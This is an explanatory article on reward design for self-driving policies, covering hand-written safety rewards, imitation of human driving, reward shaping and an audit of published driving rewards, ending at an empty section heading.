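# Combining a hand-written safety reward with a learned imitation reward in autonomous driving

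## Rewards, demonstrations and the reason for using both

A self-driving car has to decide, several times a second, how far to turn the wheel and how hard to accelerate or brake. It makes these decisions using a driving policy, which in current research is usually a neural network. The network takes in the state, a description of the current situation (the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, the lanes, the traffic lights, the route), and returns a probability for each possible action. Engineers can write a rule that scores good and bad outcomes and train the network to score well, or they can record people driving and train the network to imitate them. Some systems use both methods, although the action that scores best is not always the one a human driver would take.

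### Learning from a reward

A reward is a number that the training program assigns to each time step of a drive, such as minus one for hitting something or plus one for reaching the destination. In reinforcement learning, the policy drives, nearly always in a simulator. The program adds up the rewards, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to higher totals more likely. After millions or billions of steps, the policy drives in a way that scores well, which may include behaviour that nobody foresaw.

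The total is usually a discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

R(s_0, a_0) + γ R(s_1, a_1) + γ² R(s_2, a_2) + …

Here s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action taken there, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below one. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all the ways the traffic might unfold. The Waymo study *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) set γ to 0.92, so a collision thirty steps ahead weighs about 8% as much as one now.

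Discounting changes how the car drives because it makes a reward worth more the sooner it arrives. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a policy whose only rewards were +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The policy hurried, even though it was not rewarded for speed itself. Compared with the humans who had driven the same scenes, it was off by 13.3 metres along the direction of travel but only 2.4 metres sideways, so it followed roughly the human route but drove much too fast.

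### Learning from recordings

Behaviour cloning trains a policy π without a reward, using ordinary supervised learning on recorded pairs of state s and human action a. It makes the recorded actions as probable as possible by maximising the average of log π(a | s) over the demonstrations.

In driving, unlike in labelling photographs, each action affects what the driver sees next. Suppose a cloned policy steers a little too far to the right. The car is now closer to the kerb than it usually was in the recordings, so the network has few examples of what to do and its next action is more likely to be wrong too. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps on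 its own, because one early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. With ten decisions a second for ten seconds and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound allows ten mistakes per drive, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later steps. This is a worst case, but in some problems the number of mistakes does grow this fast.

DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) lets the learned policy drive, has the expert supply the right action for the states the policy reached, adds these examples to the data and trains the policy again. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T, the number of time steps, instead of T².

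The problem is worse with continuous controls. The T²ε bound assumes that the learner can usually match the expert's action exactly, which is reasonable for a short list of discrete moves but unrealistic for a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that when a smooth, deterministic policy is trained only on an expert's recordings, its error in use can exceed its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Driving falls between the discrete and continuous cases, because its controls are continuous but a policy can choose from a coarse grid of them, as the cloned policy that Lu and colleagues used as a baseline does with 217 combinations of steering and acceleration.

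The theorem has exceptions. Sufficiently spread-out demonstrations avoid the blow-up, and policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues. The proof also assumes that the learner does not know the system's dynamics. This condition probably matters most for driving, because engineers understand vehicle motion well enough to simulate it. A policy trained in a simulator is exposed to the results of its own mistakes during training.

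### Replayed traffic and self-play

A simulator needs other road users, and how they behave limits what a test can reveal.

In log replay, the other cars repeat their recorded movements. People really drove those paths, and every run is repeatable. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive traffic but tests with replay, so that the quality of the simulated traffic does not affect its measure of the tested car's ability. However, replayed cars do not react to the tested car. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan driving benchmark, notes that the simulation quickly diverges once the tested car departs from the recording. If the tested car drives slightly slower than the human did, the replayed car behind can run into it, where a real driver would have braked.

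*SimNet* (2021) documents such false alarms, and also a real fault that replay had hidden. The planner being tested had learned to set off when the car behind it moved slightly. In replay that car always moved on schedule, but in reactive traffic it never did, so the planner stayed stopped at the intersection.

Self-play fills the road with copies of the policy itself. The traffic reacts, improves as the policy improves, and requires only computing time. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, ran self-play for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human data. Their policy, Gigaflow, averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. That result shows that the copies can drive safely with each other, but not whether they could do so with people. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks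 in Self-Play Driving*, built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line would collide if both kept going. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, and hiding the stop lines from the policy changed its yielding in only one scene. The copies avoided collisions by following their own convention, which a human driver relying on the traffic code would not have known.

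A policy can also overfit to replayed traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against replayed traffic, and these caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of replayed scenes and in 0.8 to 1.2% of self-play scenes. As a compromise, many benchmarks use traffic that reacts crudely by following a formula, typically the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's speed from the gap to the car ahead. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined 187 collisions on one benchmark and attributed 55.6% of them to formula-driven cars behaving in ways the tested vehicle could not avoid, such as swerving straight into it. None of these tests includes a live human driver, so they are all proxies for driving among people.

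### Three objectives

"The reward" can mean at least three different things in this field, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The intended objective, R*, is what the designers and everyone affected by the car want. Nobody has written it down in full, so people can argue about it but can't run it as a function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists some of what it would have to cover: progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and the effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. The weights would differ between regions and between the people whose interests count. Knox and colleagues also found no research on how to measure how well a candidate reward matches those interests.

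The hand-written reward, R_safe, is a function that anyone can run, and engineers choose its terms and thresholds. Lu and colleagues use two terms, one for closeness to other vehicles and one for closeness to the road edge. The first is a penalty that begins when the gap to another vehicle falls below one metre and grows as the gap shrinks.

The imitation reward, R_im, is a learned score of how closely driving resembles recorded human driving. A simple version is the logarithm of the probability that a model of human drivers assigns to an action. R_im is based on what people did, which can differ from what they would endorse on reflection.

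### Bias, noise and imperfect training

A reward is biased when, in some kind of situation, it systematically scores a behaviour too high or too low relative to the alternatives, as measured against R*. Adding the same constant to every option's score in a single choice is not a bias, because it doesn't change the ranking. Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking either, but the scale matters once the reward is combined with a second one.

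Noise is random error that averages out, as when a distance sensor reads 20 cm too long as often as 20 cm too short. A sensor that always reads 20 cm short is biased. However, a reward formula can turn noise into bias. When a car is exactly one metre from an obstacle, for example, the closeness penalty should be zero. With the noisy sensor, it is zero half the time and 0.2 the other half, so the average penalty is 0.1.

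Imperfect training means that a policy fails to maximise even the reward the engineers wrote. Sisask and colleagues report a case of bias and a likely case of imperfect training in a single policy. Their reward penalised crossing a stop line on red, but the line spanned only the lane entering the intersection, so the policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane to go round it. About 16% of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected were of this kind. The same policy stopped halfway through some tight turns although it had room to finish them, which they attribute to road shapes missing from the training map. More varied maps might well fix the stalling, but they would not stop the policy from going round stop lines, because doing so already incurs no penalty.

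### Why use both

Recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no crashes. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) named this problem, and *RCG* (2025) reports that safety-critical events are nearly absent from the common driving datasets. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) gives an older US figure of one crash per 160,000 vehicle miles. At that rate, the Waymo dataset behind *Imitation Is Not Enough*, which covers a little over 100,000 miles, would contain less than one crash. Crash rates are uncertain, since over half of US crashes in 2019 were never reported to the police, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). But even if the true rate were ten times higher, the dataset would contain only a handful of crashes.

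A cloned policy learns the distances that people keep, but it gets no signal of what those distances are for. The cloning objective measures how improbable the policy made the human's action, and it penalizes the same improbability equally beside a pedestrian and on an empty road. A collision penalty supplies the missing signal. It also works in scenes that nobody has recorded. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues generate sudden cut-ins and hard braking in simulation, where there are no human demonstrations and only the reward can provide a training signal.

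Hand-written rewards also leave out much of what demonstrations show. A short list of penalties contains nothing about convention or courtesy, and the easiest way to avoid a penalty is often to slow down, as the reward-only policy of Zhang and colleagues did. The reward used by Sisask and colleagues had no term for how to treat pedestrians, and their policy stopped for people waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of 64 test scenes. Engineers can add a term for that, but other terms are harder to write. Sisask and colleagues say they have yet to find a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line. Recordings of human drivers contain many examples of yielding, without anyone having to define it.

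Gigaflow beat the previous best results on three benchmarks without recordings of human driving, using what Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call a minimalistic reward. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned reward terms in the same system, plus extensive randomisation, and want human data to replace this work. Sisask and colleagues followed a similar approach with networks a tenth of the size and fell well short. Gigaflow's success suggests that human data reduces this work but is not strictly required. Recordings are still the obvious source for driving conventions that engineers cannot write down.

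### A double-parked van

A car comes up behind a van double-parked in a city street. The car can wait, pass close with 0.6 m of clearance, or pass wide with 1.2 m. These numbers are illustrative. This is a single choice with no later steps, so discounting does not apply. The safety reward has the form of the closeness term in Lu and colleagues: R_safe = min(clearance − 1 m, 0).

| Option | Clearance | Share of human drivers | R_safe |
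|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | more than 1 m, behind the van | 10% | 0 |
| Pass close | 0.6 m | 70% | −0.4 |
| Pass wide | 1.2 m | 20% | 0 |

A perfectly cloned policy reproduces the human shares and passes close seven times in ten. A policy that maximises R_safe never passes close, but it may wait behind the van indefinitely, because R_safe scores waiting and passing wide equally. If the imitation reward is the logarithm of the human share, its values are −2.30 for waiting, −0.36 for passing close and −1.61 for passing wide. The two rewards therefore conflict, because waiting ranks last under the imitation reward and joint first under R_safe.

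Which of them is closer to R* depends on facts that the table leaves out. If someone is about to step out of the van, 0.6 m is too little. In one test scene from Lu and colleagues, a policy trained by imitation alone hit a pedestrian leaving a double-parked car. If the van is empty and the traffic slow, the 70% may well be right, and the −0.4 is a biased penalty on ordinary driving. If passing wide means crossing into the path of an oncoming bus, the zero in the bottom row is wrong.

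## Hand-written driving rewards and their errors

The safety reward in the van example has a single term, but a reward for a whole drive needs several. Published rewards use much the same terms, and the reward in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) is typical of current work. Its safety terms penalise leaving the drivable area and colliding, with larger penalties for collisions at higher impact speeds. Its rule terms penalise running red lights, driving against the lane direction, speeding and reversing. Its progress terms add a small reward for speed along the lane and a bonus at the goal, and subtract a small amount at every time step to discourage stalling. It also has comfort terms, which in most rewards penalise hard acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

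The weights in a reward matter as much as the choice of terms. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use, came out in 2017 with a reward that gave one point per metre of progress and took off two points when the car moved fully onto the sidewalk. According to the formula as Knox and colleagues reproduce it, a collision with maximum damage took off 0.00002 points, the amount it gave for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The collision also ended the drive, so the only real deterrent was losing the points for the remaining metres.

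### Outcomes and ways of driving

A collision is an outcome that people care about for its own sake, whereas keeping to the middle of the lane is a way of driving that usually goes with good outcomes. Knox and colleagues summarize the standard textbook advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Adding rewards for a way of driving to the rewards for outcomes is called reward shaping.

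Engineers reward behavior such as staying in the lane because outcomes are infrequent and come late. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward that exactly matches the true measure of success is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A policy that starts out driving at random may never reach its destination, in which case it never receives the 1 and has nothing to learn from. A small reward for staying in the lane gives it something to improve on from the start.

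A reward term that hints at how to drive well still counts in situations where the hint is wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car changes lanes to avoid a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues found published rewards that encouraged overtaking, steering straight at all times, and keeping the turn signal off.

The line between outcomes and shaping is not always clear. Knox and colleagues count a penalty for getting close to other vehicles as shaping, which would make the van example's R_safe a pure shaping reward. The fright people feel when a car passes at 0.6 m could count as an outcome, but then the penalty should depend on whether anyone is there, and a formula based on clearance alone does not.

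### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a form of shaping that cannot mislead in this way. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising each state is, and rewards changes in it:

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s. Over a drive of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

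Every term in the middle cancels. If the potential is zero wherever a drive can end, the total is −Φ(s_0), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore adds the same total to every policy from a given start, so it cannot change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues call this property policy invariance. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of shaping guarantees it without knowledge of how the environment behaves.

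If a car moves 0.8 m off the lane centre for 30 time steps to give a cyclist room, an ordinary lane-centre penalty of 0.5 points per metre per step subtracts 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. By comparison, three of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined subtract only 10 points for a collision. If the lane-centre term is instead based on a potential, Φ = −0.5 × offset, with γ = 1 for simplicity, the car loses 0.4 points when it pulls out, loses nothing while it stays out, and gains 0.4 when it returns. The policy still gets an immediate signal about where the centre is, but giving the cyclist room carries no net penalty.

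A reward of one point per metre of progress counts as potential-based shaping, with the metres covered as the potential, only if the potential returns to zero when the drive ends. A car that crashed after 500 m would then lose the 500 points it had earned. Driving rewards normally don't remove those points, so progress becomes part of the objective instead of only guiding learning, and a drive that ends in a crash can still score well.

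### An audit of nineteen papers

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They reconstructed the reward in detail for ten of these papers, largely by writing to the researchers who designed it. They then applied eight checks to the rewards. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others calls for a closer look.

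| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | The reward ranks two drives differently from nearly all people | 7 of 9 testable rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
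| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies show a bad habit that raises their score | No catastrophic case; one racing policy that kept to the track centre |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that people care about | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked right | All 8 papers whose designers described their process |
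| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the conditions that end a drive | 9 of 10 |

Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used reward shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy. Only two acknowledged that they were using shaping. One of these, on a racing game, noted that its cars missed the fastest line because the reward favored the middle of the track.

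To test whether the rewards rank outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues compared a good drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards score the crashed drive higher, though nobody would choose it. One of them adds the car's speed in km/h to its score ten times a second. Driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h takes 30 seconds and adds 18,000 points. The collision subtracts 100 points, and one second in the oncoming lane subtracts 1,000. The crashed drive therefore ends with 16,900 points and the parked car with none.

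All nine rewards score a completed drive above a crashed one, so none of them makes crashing worthwhile in itself. The fault appears when making the trip risks a crash, as in fog or on ice, and the safe choice is not to go.

### How many crashes a reward tolerates

The two rewards that rank the parked car above the crash can still put the wrong price on risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues imagine a policy that completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. They look for the p at which driving and parking have the same expected score, where G is the total reward of a drive, without discounting:

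G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Solving for p gives

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

In their illustration, a completed trip scores 10, a parked car −5 and a crash −10. Driving and parking then have the same average score when the probability of completing a trip is p = 5/20 = 0.25, with the other three trips in four ending in a crash. At that rate there are p/(1 − p) = 1/3 completed trips per crash, plus the half trip that ended in the crash. If trips are 1 km long, the car drives 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83 km per crash.

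The same formula can also give the crash penalty that corresponds to an acceptable crash rate. If a completed trip scores 1, a parked car 0 and a crash −C, the break-even point is C completed trips per crash. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a US average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. With trips of 10 km, C must be about 83,000 for the reward to break even at that rate. Cornelisse and colleagues used a reward of +1 and −1, so C = 1 and the break-even point is one crash per completed trip. Their policies crash far less often than that, because a policy that can avoid a crash still scores better by avoiding it. The test measures the highest crash rate at which driving scores at least as well as parking, which can be much higher than the trained policy's actual crash rate.

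One of the two rewards that passed the ordering check was for crossing an intersection. It gives 0.8 for success, −1 for waiting until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash, so it breaks even at a p of about 0.83, or five successful crossings per crash. The other, from the LeTS-Drive system, breaks even at about 25 trips of 40 m per crash, or roughly 1 km of driving. To estimate a crash rate for drunk teenage drivers, Knox and colleagues took the rate for US drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. LeTS-Drive's reward was the strictest of the nine, but its break-even crash rate is still 2,000 times the rate for those drivers. The seven rewards that failed the ordering check have no break-even point, because crashing halfway every time scores better than staying parked.

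These figures rest on guesses about trip lengths and speeds, and the racing game should not have to meet road standards, as Knox and colleagues say. A factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for such errors. A more serious objection is that nobody designed these rewards to decide whether a car should leave its parking space, but the same exchange rate applies during the drive, for example when the car must choose between pulling out into a short gap and waiting for a longer one.

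The main objection to strict penalties is that they can stop a policy from learning to drive. With C = 10, a new policy that crashes on half its trips scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 on average for driving and 0 for parking, so it learns to stay parked and never gets the practice it needs. A policy that crashes on 1% of its trips would score 0.89 and keep driving. With C = 83,000, even a policy that drives very well would start out parked.

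Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that it is a training problem and that designers should not change the goal to solve it. The size of penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it drives, whereas the true reward should be the same for a beginner and an expert. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Once the penalty reaches that value, the earlier, smaller penalty no longer affects which policy is best. They did not test either remedy. A policy cloned from human drivers is an obvious candidate for the first.

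### Where the bias comes from

The simplest source of bias is an outcome that the reward leaves out. If a reward includes progress but not passenger comfort, harsh acceleration carries no penalty. Sisask and colleagues attribute part of their policy's shortfall on benchmarks to the lack of an incentive to stop at stop signs.

Other errors come from how the terms are weighted against each other. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and no obvious formula converts these into metres of progress. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. This has some precedent, since governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A passenger's fright when the car brakes late would be harder to price.

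Even progress is hard to measure properly. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers exactly halfway, and another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both make the same average progress, so a reward per metre scores them equally. Knox and colleagues would rather use the service that cancels, as most commuters probably would. Distance is a proxy for getting people where they want to go, but a car that stops short is still rewarded for the distance it covered.

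Double counting occurs when two reward terms penalise the same harm. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, damage to the car counts twice. The designer then has trouble working out how heavily the combined reward penalises a collision.

Discounting can distort a reward even when each of its terms is sensible. Suppose a goal worth 1 point lies just beyond a red light, running the light carries a penalty of 0.8, and the discount factor γ is 0.99 per step, with ten steps a second. Running the light scores 0.2. Waiting 10 seconds scores 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so waiting is better. A 16-second wait scores only about 0.2, and for any longer light the best policy is to run it. Knox lists discounting as a separate source of misalignment in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues dealt with the problem in Gigaflow by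 limiting red lights to 10 seconds during training, and they report that the policy still coped with much longer lights in the benchmarks.

All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards by trial and error. They picked some terms, trained a policy, looked at how it drove, adjusted the reward and tried again. This catches blatant loopholes, which may be why the review found none. It also fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one set of roads and one length of training. Designers probably train the final policy for longer than the trial versions, so they use the reward under conditions in which nobody has checked it.

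Booth and colleagues watched experts design rewards in a controlled study and found this kind of overfitting. They also found that experts tend to judge how good each action is in each state, one moment at a time. A learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over the whole drive, so scores that seem sensible individually can add up to favour bad driving. The study's setting was probably far simpler than driving, since *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) reports that Booth and colleagues showed practitioners struggling with Hungry-Thirsty, a small artificial test problem. Driving has more terms to balance, so there is little reason to expect designers to do better there.

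Knox and colleagues consider trial and error legitimate in two cases. Designers may tune a shaping reward that they keep separate from the true reward, and they may change the true reward when they learn something about what they want by observing a policy's behaviour.

### Gigaflow: nine terms with random weights

Gigaflow's reward is a sum of nine terms. It adds points for reaching waypoints and the final goal, for keeping to the lane, and for forward speed. It subtracts points for collisions, leaving the road, discomfort, reversing and crossing a stop line on red, and a small amount for each time step. The time penalty does not apply while the car is stationary, which makes the policy more likely to wait at lights and intersections.

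Several of these terms count as reward shaping by the audit's standards. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say the speed term makes early training faster and helps avoid gridlock. The lane term includes a reward for staying centred.

Unlike systems with fixed reward weights, Gigaflow gives each simulated driver its own random weights at the start of an episode and feeds them to the policy as an input. The same network controls every driver, but those with a low collision weight take risks and those with a high one are cautious. No driver can see the others' weights, so the policy has to cope with reckless neighbours, including a few that drive against the traffic. After training, engineers can set the driving style by choosing the weights, without retraining.

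This removes much of the guesswork in choosing the exchange rates, because engineers can compare many settings on one trained policy. They still have to decide which setting is right, and no setting accounts for an outcome that none of the nine terms measures.

Variety in the reward weights may matter more than the number of terms. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares policies trained in self-play on a simple reward (goal, collisions and leaving the road) with policies trained on a complex one that adds terms such as comfort and lane alignment. Both had a gap in performance between traffic made up of copies of a self-play policy and traffic made up of formula-driven cars, and the gap was larger with the complex reward. According to the paper, Gigaflow's randomised weights close gaps of this kind.

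### CaRL: one term with deductions

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) started from Roach, a popular CARLA planner whose reward adds up scores for matching a desired speed, position and heading. Hand-written rules compute these desired values, so the policy can drive no better than those rules.

Roach's reward also makes sense at each moment but can favor bad driving when added up over time. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red, which earned reward without any risk of a collision. Most stopped doing this with more training, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights.

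CaRL's reward has one source of points, the percentage of the route that the car completes in each time step:

r_t = RC_t × (product of the penalty factors p_t) − T

RC_t is the route completed in step t. Each factor p_t is 1 when the car behaves well and lower otherwise. For example, one factor falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the speed limit to 8 km/h above it, and another is 0.5 when the car is on course to hit something within a second. Serious failures, such as colliding, leaving the road or running a red light, end the drive, so the car can collect no more points. T is an extra deduction of 1 point for collisions and red lights, and is zero otherwise.

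The penalty factors multiply the points for progress, so they can reduce a step's points to zero but never below it. A comfort or speeding penalty therefore never makes a moving car score less than a parked one, which removes one reason for a policy early in training to stop driving. A route is worth at most 100 points, all of them for progress, so waiting at a green light earns nothing.

Jaeger and colleagues tested both rewards with two batch sizes, meaning the amount of simulated driving used for each update of the network. They measured performance by CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. With small batches, Roach's reward scored 34 and CaRL's scored 21. With batches four times as large, Roach's score fell to 2 because the policy got stuck not driving on many routes, while CaRL's rose to 38. Large batches allow training to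 be split across many computers, and with 30 times as much data CaRL reached 64.

CaRL's reward has a simple structure, but its appendix lists six conditions that end a drive and five that reduce progress, most with hand-chosen thresholds. One of the five penalizes distance from the lane centre. Jaeger and colleagues say their reward specifies what to do, not how, yet they kept this term because the driving looked unnatural without it. For the nuPlan benchmark, they had to allow half a metre of deviation because cars parked at the roadside can make the centre a poor place to drive.

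The reward also fails the crash-or-park check. Leaving the penalty factors aside, a CARLA drive that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, and a car that never moves scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small in this 2025 reward so that policies early in training would not lose points by starting to drive, which is the earlier objection about learning.

On nuPlan, where simulations last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier, the same formula led policies to drive aggressively for quick progress and take less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues added a survival bonus that makes up 60 of the 100 available points and accrues evenly over time. A parked car now scores 60, correctly ranking above a car that crashes halfway, which scores about 50. However, a policy that crashes roughly four times for each completed drive still scores as well on average as a parked car.

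Another principle behind CaRL is that the optimal policy under the reward should also get the best benchmark score. When Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt the reward to copy nuPlan's weights and doubled the training data, the nuPlan score in replayed traffic rose from 91.3 to 93.9. But in preliminary tests, the same kind of reward made driving in CARLA worse.

A reward designed to match a benchmark adopts that benchmark's definition of good driving, and the definitions differ. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out. nuPlan's score ignores red lights, so running one can raise the score by saving time and avoiding hard braking. Jaeger and colleagues also left red lights and stop signs out of their nuPlan reward, partly because the recordings regularly show human drivers crossing them, sometimes because of labelling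 errors and sometimes because the drivers really did.

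## Rewards learned from human driving and their errors

Recordings of human driving contain positions, speeds and headings, but no rewards. To derive a reward from them, researchers measure how closely a policy's driving resembles human driving, using one of four methods. They can score the policy against the action the human took, use a model of human traffic to score the action the policy took, train a classifier to distinguish human driving from the policy's, or infer what the drivers were trying to achieve.

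### Likelihood under the policy and under a traffic model

Behaviour cloning, as described earlier, rewards the policy for giving a high probability to the recorded human actions. Over N recorded steps, the score is

(1/N) Σ log π(a_human | s)

With continuous controls, the policy often outputs a bell curve over steering and acceleration, as in the highway driver models in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020). The formula then mainly rewards a small squared distance from the recorded action. This works badly when drivers respond to the same situation in different ways. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the best-fitting single bell curve peaks in the middle, at the obstacle.

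Cloning needs a recorded human action for every state it scores. A policy driving in a simulator soon reaches states that nobody recorded, so reinforcement learning can't use this formula as a reward there. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, solve this by training a traffic model on recordings, freezing it, and using it to score the policy's own action:

R_im(s, a) = log π_ref(a | s)

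Here π_ref is the frozen model. It represents driving as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 200 short movements, similar to how a language model represents text. It can score every simulated car at every step, but in unfamiliar situations the score is only an extrapolation.

The two formulas look alike but favour different policies. In the van example, cloning favours a policy that reproduces the human shares of 10% waiting, 70% passing close and 20% passing wide. Under the log-probability reward, that policy averages

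0.1 × (−2.30) + 0.7 × (−0.36) + 0.2 × (−1.61) = −0.80

while a policy that always passes close scores −0.36. The log-probability reward therefore favours the most common action over the human mix. Chang and colleagues saw this in training, where the log-probability reward on its own made the policy's actions more likely under the traffic model but less varied.

### A classifier as the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a method, usually called GAIL, in which the reward changes as the policy learns. A classifier called the discriminator, D(s, a), estimates the probability that a state and action came from a human recording and not from the policy. In each round of training, the policy drives in the simulator, the discriminator trains on a mixture of human and policy driving, and the policy then trains on a reward for looking human. A common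 choice is

R_im(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a))

Ho and Ermon's own formulas look reversed because their D is the probability that the driving came from the policy.

For any given policy, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ_human(s, a) / [ρ_human(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)]

where ρ, the occupancy, measures how often a driver is in state s and takes action a there. Ho and Ermon show that the policy and discriminator together minimise a distance between the two occupancies, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when they are equal.

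Suppose a policy waits behind the van 60% of the time, passes close 20% of the time and passes wide 20% of the time. The discriminator's values are 0.14 for waiting, 0.78 for passing close and 0.50 for passing wide, which give rewards of 0.15, 1.50 and 0.69. Passing close gets the highest reward because the policy does it less often than people do. Once the policy matches the human shares, the discriminator's value is 0.5 for every option and all three get a reward of 0.69. Equal rewards avoid the log-probability reward's preference for the most common action, but they also make the final discriminator useless for training another policy from scratch.

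Because occupancy covers states as well as actions, GAIL also penalises drifting into places where people don't drive. Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared it with cloning on 45 minutes of recorded traffic from a 640-metre stretch of highway in Los Angeles. The cloned policies did well over short periods, but their errors accumulated. Of the learned policies, only those trained with GAIL stayed on the road for long stretches, and they collided less often than the cloned ones. The best GAIL policy rarely took extreme actions, so it matched the human data less well on hard braking. This gap is worrying because hard braking sometimes prevents a crash. Bhattacharyya and colleagues later added hand-written penalties to the learned reward, in a method called RAIL.

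### Inferring what the drivers wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from human behaviour and works backwards to a reward that would explain it. The reward r_θ has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights on speed, clearance and comfort. To fit them, the method needs a model of how drivers act on a reward. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes that they choose better actions more often, but not always:

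π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q(s, a) = r_θ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

Q is the value of taking an action now and continuing in the same way afterwards, and V is the value of the state. The algorithm adjusts θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Many versions solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate θ, and Ho and Ermon designed GAIL partly to avoid that computation.

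An inferred reward can be useful in places where the recorded actions are not. If the method has learned how drivers trade time against clearance, a policy can apply that trade-off on a road with a different layout. The log-probability reward is closely related. Taking logarithms of the first equation and substituting the second gives

log π(a | s) = r_θ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

The last two terms are potential-based shaping, with V as the potential. Both rewards would therefore have the same best policy if people drove according to the maximum-entropy model, a traffic model had learned their probabilities exactly, and V were zero wherever a drive can end. This also assumes that the roads and traffic behave as they did in the recordings. If they change, the shaping terms no longer match them, and the log-probability reward can lead to a worse policy.

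The same equation shows why recorded driving is not enough to identify a single reward. Adding any potential-based shaping to r_θ leaves behaviour unchanged, so the shaped reward explains the recordings as well as r_θ does.

### Rewards that depend on how long a drive lasts

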